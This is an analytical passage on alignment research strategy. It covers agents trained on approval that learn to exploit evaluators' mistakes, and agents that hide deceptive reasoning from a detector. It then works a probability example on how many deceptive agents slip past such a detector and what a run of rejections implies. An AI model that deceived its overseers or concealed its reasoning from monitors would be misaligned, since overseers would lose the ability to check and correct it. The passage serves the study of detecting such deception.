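Critics have asked how people who can't tell good alignment research from bad could train an agent to produce the good kind. An agent that learns from their approval may learn to exploit their mistakes. The proposal is to train agents mainly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, in the hope that their honesty and skill carry over to questions without such answers. That hope is the weakest part of the argument, because people would be unable to check the agent's conclusions about alignment.

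Another dispute concerns what to do when a detector finds that an agent is reasoning deceptively. Further training may only teach the agent to hide its reasoning, so the developer could instead discard the agent and train a new one by a different method, using the detector only to accept or reject the result. Suppose half of all new agents are deceptive, and the detector passes every honest agent and 10 per cent of deceptive ones. The chance that an accepted agent is deceptive is

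$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9 \text{ per cent}$$

and as long as the attempts are independent, it stays at 9 per cent however many agents the developer rejects first.

The calculation fails if every available method produces deceptive agents. One in ten would still pass, so a developer that kept trying would eventually approve one. A record of the rejections would give some warning, because nine in a row are 512 times as likely if all the agents are deceptive as if only half are. A developer with that record should not trust the tenth agent just because it passed.
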